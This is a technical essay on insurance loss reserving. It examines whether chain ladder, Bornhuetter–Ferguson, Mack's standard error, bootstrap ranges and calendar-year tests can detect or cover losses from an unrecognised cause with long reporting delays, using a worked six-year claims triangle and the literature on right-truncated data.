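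With a prior, an actuary can give a single estimate in these cases, but the estimate stays close to the prior when p is small. Jewell uses a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b. After E exposure-years without a report, the mean becomes a/(b + E × p). If a = 1 and b = 10, the actuary initially expects 0.1 claims per exposure-year. After 1,000 exposure-years with no reports, the estimate falls to about 0.001 if all claims would have been reported (p = 1), to 0.05 if 1 per cent would have been (p = 0.01), and to 0.099 if only one in 10,000 would have been (p = 0.0001).

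An actuary also cannot easily learn both the rate and the delays from the same few reports. Jewell shows that no statistical method can separate the two when an insurer knows only how many claims it has received from a single year, and not their dates. The same count could be nearly all of a small total or a small part of a large one. Jewell simulated a year with 100 claims, of which 74 had arrived after four years. The model predicted about 20 more claims when it had the dates of each accident and report, but more than 3,000 when it had only the count.

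Jewell then made the prior for the average delay more and more precise. The count-only forecast became reasonable, at about 33 claims, only when the prior fixed the two-year average delay to within roughly a quarter of a year, which Jewell calls an extraordinary amount of precision. He still favours a Bayesian approach because, he argues, actuaries always have some prior information about claim rates and reporting delays. That assumption is reasonable for burglaries or back injuries, which insurers have handled for generations. Nobody has gathered such information about a cause nobody has thought of, so its prior can only come from experience with other causes or from judgment.

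### Delays longer than the record

Insurers usually know the dates of accidents and claims, so they can estimate how long claims take to arrive. But they can only measure the delays of claims that have already arrived. If an accident happened two years ago and its claim will take five years to arrive, it is not yet in the data. The records leave out every accident whose claim delay is longer than the time since the accident, which statisticians call right truncation.

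Much of the theory comes from the early years of AIDS. Some patients had caught the virus from a blood transfusion, so researchers could work out the date of infection and measure the time until the disease appeared. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, explain that such people come under observation only when the disease appears, and that researchers then look back to find the date of infection. The data therefore left out everyone who was infected but still healthy. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, note that nobody knew how many people had caught the virus from transfusions. In an earlier paper on transfusion cases, Kalbfleisch and Lawless found that this made it hard to estimate either the total number infected or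 the percentiles of the delay between infection and disease.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, set out why. Let g(x) be the probability that a case begins at time x, f(t) the probability that its delay is t, and F(t) the probability that its delay is t or less. Data collection runs from time 0 to time τ, so a case enters the records only if x + t is no greater than τ. The probability that a recorded case has start x and delay t is

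g(x) × f(t) / Σ g(x′) × F(τ − x′)

where the sum runs over all possible starting times x′. Now halve the probability of every delay up to τ, and move the other half to delays longer than τ. The top of the fraction halves and so does the bottom, so the probability of every possible record stays the same. The same cancellation works for any other fraction. The records can therefore show how delays up to τ compare with one another, but F(τ), the share of all cases with delays that short, could be anything between 0 and 1.

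The six-year example fits this exactly. If each accident year's cost includes losses from the hidden cause, the true reported shares are 50/130, 80/130 and 100/130, or about 38, 62 and 77 per cent. The share then stays at 77 per cent until at least age 6. Dividing each share by 100/130 gives 50, 80 and 100 per cent, the pattern in the triangle.

Estimating the missing long delays by fitting a smooth curve to the observed ones can give widely different answers. Seaman and colleagues fitted such curves to data on 304 people in Britain who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. In this sample, the average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and only 2 per cent had lived longer than 30 days after first symptoms. Because the epidemic was growing fast, most people who would take longer to die were not yet in the data. Two common curves, each fitted in four ways, gave estimates of the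 true share above 30 days that ranged from 21 to 88 per cent. The two curves differed much less over the range of delays that the data covered than in their long-run forecasts.

Seaman and colleagues therefore warn against trusting a curve just because it fits well. They accept that if many cases began long ago and all had short delays, long delays may well be rare, but add that the population might contain a separate group with much longer delays, such as patients kept alive by ventilators. A hidden cause of loss produces such a group. In the six-year example, all the familiar claims from accident years 1 to 4 arrived within three years, but that is no evidence about when people with a different injury will claim.

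One method uses differences between groups, such as men and women, to estimate the missing share. It depends entirely on assuming that one group's chance of the event stays in a fixed ratio to the other's at every delay. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly biased, and the method's inventors discourage using it for this purpose. Another suggestion is to repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values of the missing share. This shows the uncertainty, but analysts still have to decide which values are plausible.

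The AIDS records also had a gap at the start. The transfusion patients in *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* were all diagnosed between the discovery of the disease in 1982 and the end of the study in 1986. Some had been infected before 1982, but someone who died of the disease in 1980 would not appear, because no doctor could yet have diagnosed it.

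### The same limit inside chain ladder

Chain ladder is a version of the method that statisticians use for right-truncated data. That method works backwards from the longest delay, calculating at each age the fraction of claims on file that arrived during the latest interval. In the six-year example, the fraction is zero at ages 6, 5 and 4. At age 3 it is 0.2, because 20 of the 100 claims on file arrived in the third year. At age 2 it is 0.375, because 30 of the 80 claims on file arrived in the second year.

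The method starts with a reported share of 1 at age 6 and removes these fractions one at a time. The share reported by age 2 is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the share reported by age 1 is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. These shares are the reciprocals of the chain-ladder factors to ultimate, 1.25 and 2.0. The starting value of 1 is an assumption that every claim is reported by age 6. For the insurer with the hidden cause, the starting value should have been 0.77, and refining the later steps cannot correct that error.

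Bischofberger, Hiabu and Isakson (2019), in *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data*, prove that development factors for claim payments estimate this backward-running rate, with each claim weighted by its cost. They also prove that chain ladder converges on the right answer as the number of claims grows and the time intervals shrink. One of their conditions is that no delay exceeds the period of observation. If some delays are longer, more data only produces a more precise estimate of the pattern among claims with short delays.

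The link also holds for claim counts. Verrall, Nielsen and Jessen (2010), in *Prediction of RBNS and IBNR claims using claim amounts and claim counts*, point out that for a standard Poisson-type model of reported claims, chain ladder gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed counts most probable. Crevecoeur and colleagues start from individual claims and daily data. After substituting their estimate of the accident rate, they are left with the likelihood for a right-truncated delay.

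Newer methods have the same restriction. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) lets the delay depend on the details of each claim, but requires the recorded accident dates to span more than the maximum possible delay. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) estimates the probability that each claim would have arrived by now. In this kind of weighting, a claim with a probability of one quarter represents itself and three others still to come. If a cause has produced no claims, there is nothing to weight. Machine learning may find that commercial customers report later than households, or that reporting slows over Christmas, but it finds these patterns in claims that have arrived.

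### When outside evidence fills the gap

An insurer can supplement its own claims triangle by looking further back, asking other insurers or reading medical journals. Each source can help if it covers people whom the same cause has already harmed and whose harm somebody has noticed.

A longer history helps when it covers more than the longest delay. Suppose claims from the hidden cause begin when an accident year is ten years old. An insurer with nine years of records would see the same flat rows as one with six. By the end of its twelfth year, it would have claims from the earliest accident years and could begin to measure the delay. The relevant history starts when people were first exposed to the cause, which may be long after the insurer's records begin. If the harmful product went on sale six years ago, records going back to 1950 still cover only six years of exposure to it.

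These estimates also work only if past reporting delays resemble future ones. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that analysts cannot estimate the delay pattern from the records alone if they let it change freely over time. They need an additional assumption, such as that the pattern stays the same. Such an assumption is doubtful for a hidden cause, because people may not file claims until a scientific discovery or a court ruling, so the timing depends more on the date of that event than on how long ago the injury occurred.

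An insurer that has had no claims from a cause can use data from insurers that have. A company that has just begun to insure factories can learn about industrial deafness from competitors with fifty years of claims. Pooling also helps a small insurer that has had no claims by luck, because the combined exposure of the market tightens the limit on λ × p. But if nobody has recognized the cause, p is zero for every insurer. Ten insurers identical to the six-year insurer would have identical triangles and would together reserve 700 when they needed 2,500.

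Even when other insurers have claims, their customers may differ. Fackler's method is for contracts so particular that data from other risks is not representative. An actuary who borrows a market rate then has to judge how far it applies, and the insurer's own record, which has no claims, is not enough to confirm that judgment.

Medical research has an advantage over both because it can detect harm before anyone makes a claim. Seaman and colleagues say that researchers should ideally sample people at the first event and follow them forward, so that the data include those who have not yet reached the second event. A study that tracked users of the harmful product might show how many were developing a disease. An actuary who also knew how many users the insurer's customers had could estimate the number of injuries, even with no claims on file.

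Knowing the number of people harmed also helps to estimate the reporting delay, because it supplies information that right truncation removes. In a small example from Seaman and colleagues, cases begin in one of two periods and are reported either in the same period or one period later. By the end of the second period, the records hold ten cases reported without delay and ten reported one period late. All twenty began in the first period. The delays alone suggest that half of all cases are reported without delay. But if as many cases began in the second period as in the first, some of those should also have been reported without delay, and none were. The share reported without delay must therefore be less than half.

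Not all medical data has this advantage. Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* treats these reports as right-truncated, because they include only patients whose reaction came before the analysis. Such a database can still reveal a cause earlier than claims would if somebody suspects the drug. Otherwise the cause is missing from the database, just as it is from the claims triangle.

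Research can also show that a substance causes a disease without showing what the disease will cost insurers, which depends on how many patients sue, whom they blame and what the courts award. The British deafness claims, for example, arrived years after doctors understood the harm. The research can also come late, as it did for DES.

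## Can the change be detected once claims begin to arrive?

Suppose the invented insurer's customers stop using the harmful product at the end of year 6, and the first injured people claim in year 7. The hidden cause has added 30 to the eventual cost of each accident year from 1 to 6 and nothing to accident year 7. If claims for a tenth of that added cost arrive in year 7, the claims total for each of the six older years grows by 3 more than the actuary expected.

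| Accident year | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 103 | |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 103 | | |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 103 | | | |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 103 | | | | |
| 6 | 50 | 83 | | | | | |
| 7 | 50 | | | | | | |

In data this regular, the change is easy to notice. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised insurers to work out in advance how much each accident year's claims should grow over the coming year, then compare that with the claims that arrive. This insurer expected 100 in year 7 and received 118. Twelve of the extra 18 came from accident years 1 to 4, which were expected to produce nothing. Estimating from the triangle how many more such claims will follow is much harder.

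### The reserve after the first claims

The actuary recalculates the development factors using a weighted average over all years. For the first interval, that gives (5 × 80 + 83) / (6 × 50) = 483 / 300 = 1.610. The next table shows all the factors, and what they would be if a third of the hidden cost (10 per accident year) had arrived instead of a tenth.

| Interval | Factor at the end of year 6 | Factor if a tenth arrives in year 7 | Factor if a third arrives in year 7 |
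|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 to 2 | 1.600 | 1.610 | 1.633 |
| Age 2 to 3 | 1.250 | 1.258 | 1.275 |
| Age 3 to 4 | 1.000 | 1.008 | 1.025 |
| Age 4 to 5 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.033 |
| Age 5 to 6 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.050 |
| Age 6 to 7 | | 1.030 | 1.100 |

Chain ladder then gives the following reserves, rounded to whole numbers.

| Accident year | True need, a tenth arrived | Chain ladder, a tenth arrived | True need, a third arrived | Chain ladder, a third arrived |
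|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 27 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 27 | 7 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 47 | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| 7 | 50 | 58 | 50 | 77 |
| All seven | 232 | 106 | 190 | 202 |

When a tenth of the claims have arrived, the chain-ladder reserve is less than half of what the insurer needs. Bornhuetter–Ferguson with an expected loss of 100 gives 97, which is slightly worse. When a third have arrived, the chain-ladder total of 202 is close to the true 190 only because large errors cancel. The method reserves nothing for accident year 1, which still has 20 to come, and 27 too much for accident year 7, when the product harmed nobody. An insurer that used these figures to set prices would think its newest business was much less profitable than it is.

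The estimated total is close to the correct one only around this point. As more of the hidden cost arrives, less remains to be paid, but the factors rise, which raises the estimate. If all of the hidden cost arrived in year 7, the insurer would need only 70 more, for familiar claims, but chain ladder would give 584 and Bornhuetter–Ferguson 271.

These errors occur because chain ladder has a factor for each column but none for a diagonal. In year 7, people began to claim for an old injury. This single change affected accident year 1 at age 7, accident year 2 at age 6, and so on, so it raised six factors. Chain ladder then applies all six in turn to accident year 7, as if its claims were going to get a small boost at every age. No factor applies to accident year 1, because it has already reached the last column.

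### A worsening pattern in the 1972 paper

An actuary is sometimes right to carry a few unexpected late claims forward to newer accident years. Bornhuetter and Ferguson gave an example in which not doing this leaves the reserve more than $1 million short. They were criticizing one-year methods such as Tarbell's, which scale last year's late claims to this year's volume of business.

In their example, late claims for 1969 came to $1.0 million, or 10 per cent of premiums in force. For 1970 they came to $1.5 million, or 11.54 per cent of the $13 million in premiums. Premiums in 1971 were $16.9 million, so the one-year method gives a reserve of 11.54 per cent of that, or $1.95 million.

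At the 1969 rate, late claims for 1970 would have been $1.3 million, so $200,000 was unexpected. Suppose this excess arose because claims had begun to grow more between their third and fourth reports. Newer accident years have not yet passed through that interval, and each is 30 per cent larger than the one before. The reserve should then be $3.039 million. This figure can be reproduced by starting with the normal 10 per cent, $1.69 million, and adding the $200,000 scaled up for two, three and four years of growth, which gives about $338,000, $439,000 and $571,000. Bornhuetter and Ferguson called this a "snowballing effect".

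In both examples, the first sign is a little extra growth in an old accident year, which chain ladder carries forward to newer years. This is appropriate in the 1972 example, because the same growth will recur in each newer accident year. In the six-year example, it is a mistake for accident year 7, because people stopped using the product. To tell these cases apart, an actuary has to know why the claims came late.

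### Testing the latest diagonal

Mack proposed a simple test for calendar-year effects. The actuary finds the median of each column of development factors and marks the factors above it as large and those below it as small, leaving out any equal to it. If nothing unusual happened in a calendar year, each factor on that year's diagonal is equally likely to be large or small, so the diagonal should contain roughly as many of each. The actuary counts both kinds and calculates how likely a split that uneven would be by chance. A probability below 10 per cent counts as a sign of a calendar-year effect.

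In the six-year example with a tenth of the hidden cost reported, the latest diagonal has six factors. The factor for accident year 1 drops out because it is the only one in its column, and the other five are all large. The probability that all five would fall on the same side by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 per cent, so the test detects the change in its first year.

The test only just detects the change. If the claims had begun to arrive a year earlier, the diagonal would have had only four usable factors, and the probability could not have been lower than 12.5 per cent. The test also ignores the size of the change, so the probability would be 6.25 per cent whether a thousandth, a tenth or a third of the cost had arrived. In real data, familiar claims vary from year to year, and an extra 3 per cent may not be enough to lift a factor above its column's median.

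Repeating the test for every diagonal raises the chance of a false alarm. Mack accepted this because the proposed remedy only reduces the weight of the suspect factors. De Virgilis's *Testing for Calendar Year Effect* documents the version in a standard software package, which instead calculates a single statistic for the whole triangle. This limits false alarms but may make one unusual diagonal among many ordinary ones harder to detect.

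Mack also applied the test to the ten-year triangle of reinsurance claims and found no calendar-year effect. The industry body that published the data had already removed claims for asbestos and pollution, two of the causes most likely to have produced such an effect.

### A model with calendar-year terms

Another approach is to add the missing diagonal to the model. Kuang and Nielsen describe an extended version of chain ladder in which the expected logarithm of the claims arriving in each cell is

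μ(i, j) = α(i) + β(j) + γ(i + j − 1) + δ

Here i is the accident year, j is the age, and i + j − 1 is the calendar year. The terms α, β and γ are the effects of accident year, age and calendar year, and δ is an overall level. Without γ, this is a form of ordinary chain ladder.

The three effects overlap because any two of the dates determine the third. Suppose inflation raises every payment by 5 per cent per calendar year. An actuary could describe the same figures as a 5 per cent rise from each accident year to the next, plus a 5 per cent rise with each year of age. In symbols, every μ stays the same if we add c × (i + j − 1) to γ, subtract c × i from α and subtract c × (j − 1) from β. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of data can show which description is right.

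A model with accident-year and age terms cannot attribute a steady trend to calendar year, because those terms can absorb it exactly. This does little harm while the trend lasts, because chain ladder automatically extends a constant rate of inflation into the future, as Mack notes. But if a hidden cause had been producing steadily more claims since before the triangle began, the increase would look like ordinary growth.

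A change in the trend can be detected in the data. Kuang and Nielsen rewrote the model in terms of such changes and tested whether the calendar-year terms improved the fit by more than chance would. For the twenty-year triangle from XL Group, the extended model has 57 parameters, compared with 39 for chain ladder. The p-value was 0.984, meaning that chance alone would produce at least as much improvement 98 per cent of the time. They concluded that they could ignore calendar effects in this triangle. But the test assesses all 18 additional parameters together, so it is not designed to detect a small change in the latest year.

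The model is also unsuited to a new cause because its calendar-year term multiplies every expected payment on the diagonal by the same number. That works for inflation or a strike in the claims department, but no single multiplier fits the year 7 figures in the six-year example. Accident year 7 produced the expected 50, while accident year 6 grew by 33 instead of 30 and accident year 5 by 23 instead of 20. Accident years 1 to 4 produced 3 each when the expected figure was zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

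### Extending the effect into the future

Even a perfectly measured calendar-year effect describes only the past. Every cell the actuary has to forecast lies on a later diagonal, for which the triangle provides no estimate of γ. Kuang and Nielsen say the effect must be extrapolated, with some care because of the identification problem.

*Replicating and extending chain-ladder via an age-period-cohort structure on the claim development* (2023) extrapolates the calendar-year effect using a random walk with drift, which is a steady trend with random steps around it. It recommends using data, possibly together with expert judgement, to choose the extrapolation method in practice. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) uses a simpler model with one constant rate of change for all calendar years, which needs no separate extrapolation but assumes that the future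 rate will equal the past one. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2010) designed a forecasting method for a sudden economic change that affects all accident years at once, after seeing similar features in data from the insurer RSA during the credit crunch.

Suppose the six-year insurer's actuary has correctly identified the extra 18 that arrived in year 7. If it was a one-off, the remaining need is 70, all for familiar claims. If another 18 will arrive next year and then no more, the need is 88. If 18 will arrive in each of the next nine years, it is 232, which is correct. The triangle is the same in all three cases. The actuary could choose between them by finding out how many people used the product and how long the injury takes to appear.

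*Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adjustment to chain ladder. An experience adjustment corrects how the actuary interprets past data, for instance by smoothing out noise. The actuary can test it by hiding the latest diagonals, forecasting them, and checking the result. A prospective adjustment assumes that the future will differ from the past, and Marais and Grove say that the actuary must set its size by judgment because no past data can confirm it. Bornhuetter and Ferguson made one in March 1970, when their company set up a special IBNR reserve because of a mail strike. They knew that claims were stuck in the post, so they did not have to wait for the delay to appear in the triangle.

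### How long detection takes

Crevecoeur and colleagues simulated a change in reporting under much easier conditions than those of a hidden cause. Their imaginary insurer had an average of 100 accidents a day, and claims took about three weeks on average to arrive. On 1 January 2003 the insurer launched an online tool that made it easier for customers to report claims at weekends and on holidays. They generated 1,000 datasets, each beginning in 1998.

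About a year of data after the launch was not enough to fit chain ladder to the new pattern alone, so Crevecoeur and colleagues fitted it to all the years, before and after the launch. At the end of 2003, it overestimated the number of unreported claims by an average of 12.5 per cent. Eight months later, the error was still 7.0 per cent. Their own model, which uses daily data, had average errors of 3 per cent or less on both dates. But they had given it the tool's launch date, so it could estimate separate patterns for before and after. The simulation therefore shows how quickly an insurer can adjust to a change when it knows the date, but not how quickly it could detect a change it doesn't know about.

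An insurer's own claims history is usually too short to reveal a change. *Testing Structural Changes in Panel Data with Small Fixed Panel Size* (2015) proposes a test that combines many insurers' records, because each may cover only 10 to 15 years. A change too small to detect at one company may be detectable if it happens at fifty companies in the same year. The test could help reveal an unrecognized cause of loss if injured people across the market begin to claim at about the same time, for example after a news report.

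*LSTM-Based Detection of Structural Breaks in Property Insurance Loss Reserving* (Mbrice and Panigrahi, 2026) proposes using a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network to detect such changes after hurricanes. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and learns which earlier information to keep or discard. The hope is that it would discard outdated claims patterns sooner than an average over past years can.

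Mbrice and Panigrahi use a short proof to show how slowly averages adapt to a change. If an actuary averages factors over the latest five accident years and the true factor changes, three of the five factors still come from the old pattern two years later. At least three fifths of the error then remains if claims are no larger after the change than before. The error disappears only when all five years come from the new pattern. They also prove that a network could adapt at least four periods sooner.

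That second proof assumes that the network's training data already include conditions like those after the change. Mbrice and Panigrahi acknowledge that a network trained only on claims from calm years would have no basis for recognizing the aftermath of a storm such as Hurricane Ian. They plan to supply the missing information with measurements of hurricane intensity and sea temperatures, but nobody could choose such a measurement for an unrecognized cause of loss.

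The paper reports no results. It sets out hypotheses, such as that changes will be detected at least two periods sooner in 70 per cent of cases, and a plan to test them on about 140 claims triangles from Florida and Louisiana. Those triangles share the same few storms. The test period has four major catastrophes, and the whole study has only four or five breaks. For one planned analysis, of the network's internal signals, Mbrice and Panigrahi calculate that even if all five breaks went in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Hurricanes are also an easier test than hidden causes, because everyone knows the day the storm arrived.

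### Outliers that may be first signs

An actuary who finds a factor of 1.03 in a column of 1.00s may reasonably suspect a data error or a single freak claim. Marais and Grove list excluding such factors among the routine adjustments that actuaries make by hand. They point out that an actuary who excludes a factor is also predicting that the future will not resemble the excluded observation. That prediction is sensible if the factor came from a typing error, but wrong if it reflects the first claims from a hidden cause.

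Outliers deserve attention because they can change the reserve substantially. Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues (2022), in *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving*, calculated how much a chain-ladder reserve changes when a single cell of the triangle changes. The cells in the corners usually have the greatest effect. In data from a Belgian insurer, adding a dollar to the last cell of the oldest accident year would raise the reserve for accident year 8 by 97 cents, and adding a dollar to the first cell of the oldest year would lower it by 18 cents. Bornhuetter–Ferguson reserves were generally less sensitive.

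The last cell of the oldest accident year is also where a slow cause is likely to show first, because those customers have had the most time to fall ill. In the six-year example with a tenth of the cost reported, the chain-ladder reserve rises by 36, from 70 to 106, and the 3 from accident year 1 accounts for about 19 of that increase. An actuary who dismissed the 3 as a fluke would set a reserve of 87.

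Mack's test has the same problem. When it detects a calendar-year effect, Mack treats the factors responsible as outliers and halves their weight. The next table compares this with three other ways of treating the year-7 factors. The factor for age 6 to 7 is the only one in its column, so it keeps its full weight unless the actuary discards all six year-7 factors.

| Treatment of the year-7 factors | Reserve, a tenth arrived | Reserve, a third arrived |
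|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 71 | 73 |
| Give them half weight | 100 | 177 |
| Give them full weight | 106 | 202 |
| Use only them | 139 | 344 |
| True need | 232 | 190 |

When a tenth of the cost has been reported, halving the weights moves the reserve in the wrong direction, and even relying entirely on the newest factors leaves it 93 short. When a third has been reported, relying entirely on the newest factors makes the reserve 154 too high. The best weight depends on how much of the hidden cost has already been reported, which the actuary is trying to find out.

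The testing procedure that Marais and Grove recommend for experience adjustments cannot show which weighting is better in the first year. Before year 7, all the factors in each column were equal, so every weighting would have produced the same forecast for year 7 and the same error.

*A multivariate evolutionary generalised linear model framework with adaptive estimation* (2020) offers a compromise for data with a possible break. In its example, the first calendar year looked different from the rest, and a significant correlation disappeared when that year was excluded. The proposed model keeps the unusual year but lets its influence fade over time. This works when the unusual year is the oldest, but a new cause makes the newest year unusual, and a model that adapts quickly will then move toward the last of the four treatments in the table.

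Claims handlers may be able to answer the question sooner than a statistical test can. If they read the files for the extra 18 claims and find the same injury and the same product in each, they have evidence of a common cause, and that evidence is not in the triangle. The insurer can then give those claims their own triangle, as the reinsurance industry did for asbestos. The original triangle again gives 70 for the familiar claims. The new triangle has six rows that each end in a 3, with only zeros before it, so calculating its development factors would require dividing by zero.

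## Do the published error margins cover the missing losses?

Actuaries often publish a range around a reserve. The usual ranges are not designed to cover losses from a hidden cause, though a wide enough range could cover them even if the central estimate leaves them out. The usual ranges measure how much the outcome could vary assuming the model is right, and that assumption fails when the model is missing a cause. In the six-year example, the standard error is zero even though the reserve is 180 too low.

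### What Mack's standard error measures

Mack's standard error combines two kinds of uncertainty. Process uncertainty is chance variation in future claims, which would remain even if the actuary knew the true development factors. Estimation error arises because the actuary has to estimate those factors from a few accident years. To calculate both, Mack needed a further assumption, about how much claims vary:

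Var[ C(i, k+1) | C(i, 1), …, C(i, k) ] = α(k)² × C(i, k)

The actuary estimates α(k)² from how far the observed factors at age k lie from their average. For one accident year, the squared standard error is then

U² × Σ (α(k)² / f(k)²) × (1/C(i, k) + 1/S(k))

Here U is the estimated ultimate loss. The sum runs over the intervals the accident year has yet to pass through, using projected claims for future ages. S(k) is the total of the claims at age k that the actuary used to calculate f(k). The 1/C(i, k) term gives the process uncertainty, and the 1/S(k) term gives the estimation error.

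Every term in the sum contains α(k)². In the six-year example, all accident years have the same factors, so each α(k)² is zero. The standard error is therefore also zero, even though actual losses could still differ from the estimate.

The first claims from the hidden cause make the factors vary a little. If a tenth of the hidden cost arrives in year 7, chain ladder gives a reserve of 106, and Mack's standard error for the total is about 17. The insurer needs 232, so the reserve is short by 126, more than seven standard errors. A shortfall that large would be practically impossible if the model were right.

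The chance that the model itself is wrong is usually called model risk. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (Shapland, 2019) notes that model risk does not generally follow clear statistical patterns, whereas actuaries can estimate process uncertainty, and to a lesser extent estimation error, from enough good data. Model risk is easy to confuse with "model error", which *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) uses as another name for estimation error. Estimation error does not include the chance of a missing cause.

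### What the bootstrap measures

The bootstrap produces a range by simulation. In England and Verrall's version, the actuary fits chain ladder to past payments and calculates how far each actual payment was from the fitted one, scaled for its size. A computer draws from these differences at random to build a new triangle, projects it forward, and adds random variation to the future payments. After 10,000 repetitions, the actuary has 10,000 possible reserves and can find, for example, the figure that 90 per cent of them fall below.

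If the figures in the six-year example are payments, chain ladder fits them exactly, so every difference is zero. All 10,000 triangles are then identical, and each gives a reserve of 70.

Richman and Wüthrich used another version, which samples whole claims from the insurer's files instead of differences from a fitted triangle. This keeps more detail, but the samples cannot include a cause that has produced no claims.

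### Testing the ranges against what happened

Researchers can back-test a range by taking an old triangle, calculating the range an actuary would have published, and comparing it with what the insurer eventually paid. *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2019) gives the example of a commercial motor insurer at the end of 1997. Mack's method estimated the ultimate loss for ten accident years at $38.9 million, with a standard error of $1.1 million. The actual loss was $40.1 million, at the 86th percentile of the predicted distribution.

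One such result is weak evidence against a model, because even if the model were perfect, an outcome that high should occur about one time in seven. Over many insurers, though, a tenth of the outcomes should fall above the 90th percentile, a tenth below the 10th, and so on. If too many fall at both ends, the ranges are too narrow.

Some ranges are too narrow even when the model is right. Shapland describes tests by British working parties in 2007 and 2008, which used simulated data that met every assumption of the model being tested. With ten accident years, outcomes exceeded the Mack model's 99th percentile 8.4 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 1 per cent. With a hundred accident years, the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For the bootstrap it was 2.6 per cent. A range that is too narrow in a back-test is therefore not in itself evidence of a hidden cause.

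Meyers tested Mack's method and the bootstrap on real data from 200 American triangles from 1997, 50 each from commercial motor, personal motor, workplace injury and other liability insurance. When the triangles included reserves on known claims, Mack's ranges were too narrow. When they contained only payments, both methods tended to predict losses that were too high. Hidden causes would make the predictions too low, so they can't explain the results for payments.

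An earlier test that Shapland reviews applied the bootstrap to roughly 4,850 triangles from seven kinds of insurance, covering 1989 to 2002. In homeowners insurance, about 20 per cent of outcomes were above the 90th percentile and 30 per cent were below the 10th. The errors also clustered by accident year. For 2000, 46 of 75 insurers ended up above the 90th percentile, when only seven or eight should have. For 1996, 45 of 76 ended up below the 10th.

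Chance variation at separate companies would not push most of them in the same direction. The researchers concluded that the bootstrap leaves out systemic risk, meaning market-wide changes such as inflation or new laws. Shapland thinks they overlooked a weakness in the method itself. If an accident year's first figure is unusually low, chain ladder multiplies it into a low estimate, and the bootstrap then puts too narrow a range around that estimate.

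Shapland's own back-test is much larger, covering 30,707 sets of triangles dated 1996 to 2004, from 1,679 American companies and 16 kinds of insurance, with the following nine years of results for each. Shapland ran eight models on them, including versions of chain ladder, Bornhuetter–Ferguson and Mack's method, and all of the ranges were too narrow. A weighted combination of models did better than most of them did alone. For the bootstrap of paid claims, the best single correction was to raise the standard deviation by 75.5 per cent. Even then, too many outcomes fell at the extremes, because the central estimates were too high in some years and too low in others.

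This correction is useful for familiar business because it is based on the model's past errors across many insurers, not on how well it fits one triangle. It would not help the six-year insurer, because raising a standard error of zero by 75.5 per cent leaves it at zero. If the same percentage applied to Mack's standard error in year 7, that error would rise from 17 to about 30, and the shortfall would still be more than four times as large.

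### Why the back-tests miss slow causes

Meyers and Shapland followed each accident year only to age ten. If the hidden cause in the six-year example produced its first claims in year 20, a back-test like theirs would stop at the end of year 15, and the reserve of 70 would appear to have been exactly right. Their triangles also begin no earlier than accident year 1987, so the results exclude late claims on policies from the 1960s and 1970s.

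The choice of insurers matters too. Meyers favoured insurers whose premiums and use of reinsurance were steady, because the models assume an insurer's operations have not changed much. He left out product liability and medical malpractice, where long delays are common, because too few insurers had suitable data. Shapland included both, but needed nine further years of results from every company. An insurer that collapsed under unexpected claims during those years would probably have dropped out of the sample.

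The back-tests are therefore good evidence that published ranges are too narrow for ordinary business over about ten years, but they cannot show how much wider a range must be to cover a cause that takes decades to produce claims.

### A large miss with no new cause

Richman and Wüthrich compared chain ladder estimates with the known outcomes for two small insurance datasets, each covering five accident years. One has 66,639 accident insurance claims and the other has 21,991 liability claims.

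| | Accident insurance | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the insurer still had to pay | 24,212 | 15,730 |
| Chain-ladder reserve | 23,064 | 11,526 |
| Shortfall | 1,148 | 4,204 |
| Process uncertainty | 1,429 | 1,383 |
| Estimation error | 851 | 1,413 |
| Estimated prediction error (both combined) | 1,663 | 1,977 |
| Shortfall as a share of prediction error | 69% | 213% |

The accident insurance shortfall is smaller than the estimated prediction error, so it is unremarkable. The liability shortfall is more than twice the estimated prediction error. If forecast errors were normally distributed, an error at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

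The bootstrap did not show that losses were missing. Its average reserve for the liability data was 11,531, almost the same as chain ladder's 11,526, and its estimation error was 1,201, slightly less than Mack's formula gave. The two methods agreed because both relied on the same past claims.

Richman and Wüthrich suggest that chain ladder may be unsuitable for the liability data. They do not attribute the shortfall to a new cause of loss. They split the reserve into claims that the insurer already knew about and claims still unreported. Known claims account for 2,893 of the shortfall, or 69 per cent, and unreported claims for the other 1,311. A better model of known claims might therefore have reduced the shortfall.

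### Do newer models escape the problem?

Meyers tested whether better models could fix the ranges. The existing models may have failed because rare, unforeseeable events dominate insurance losses, in which case no model would pass. But better models might also exist, so Meyers built several Bayesian ones. The most successful combines payments with reserves on known claims, and allows for changes in how quickly the insurer settles claims and for links between neighbouring accident years.

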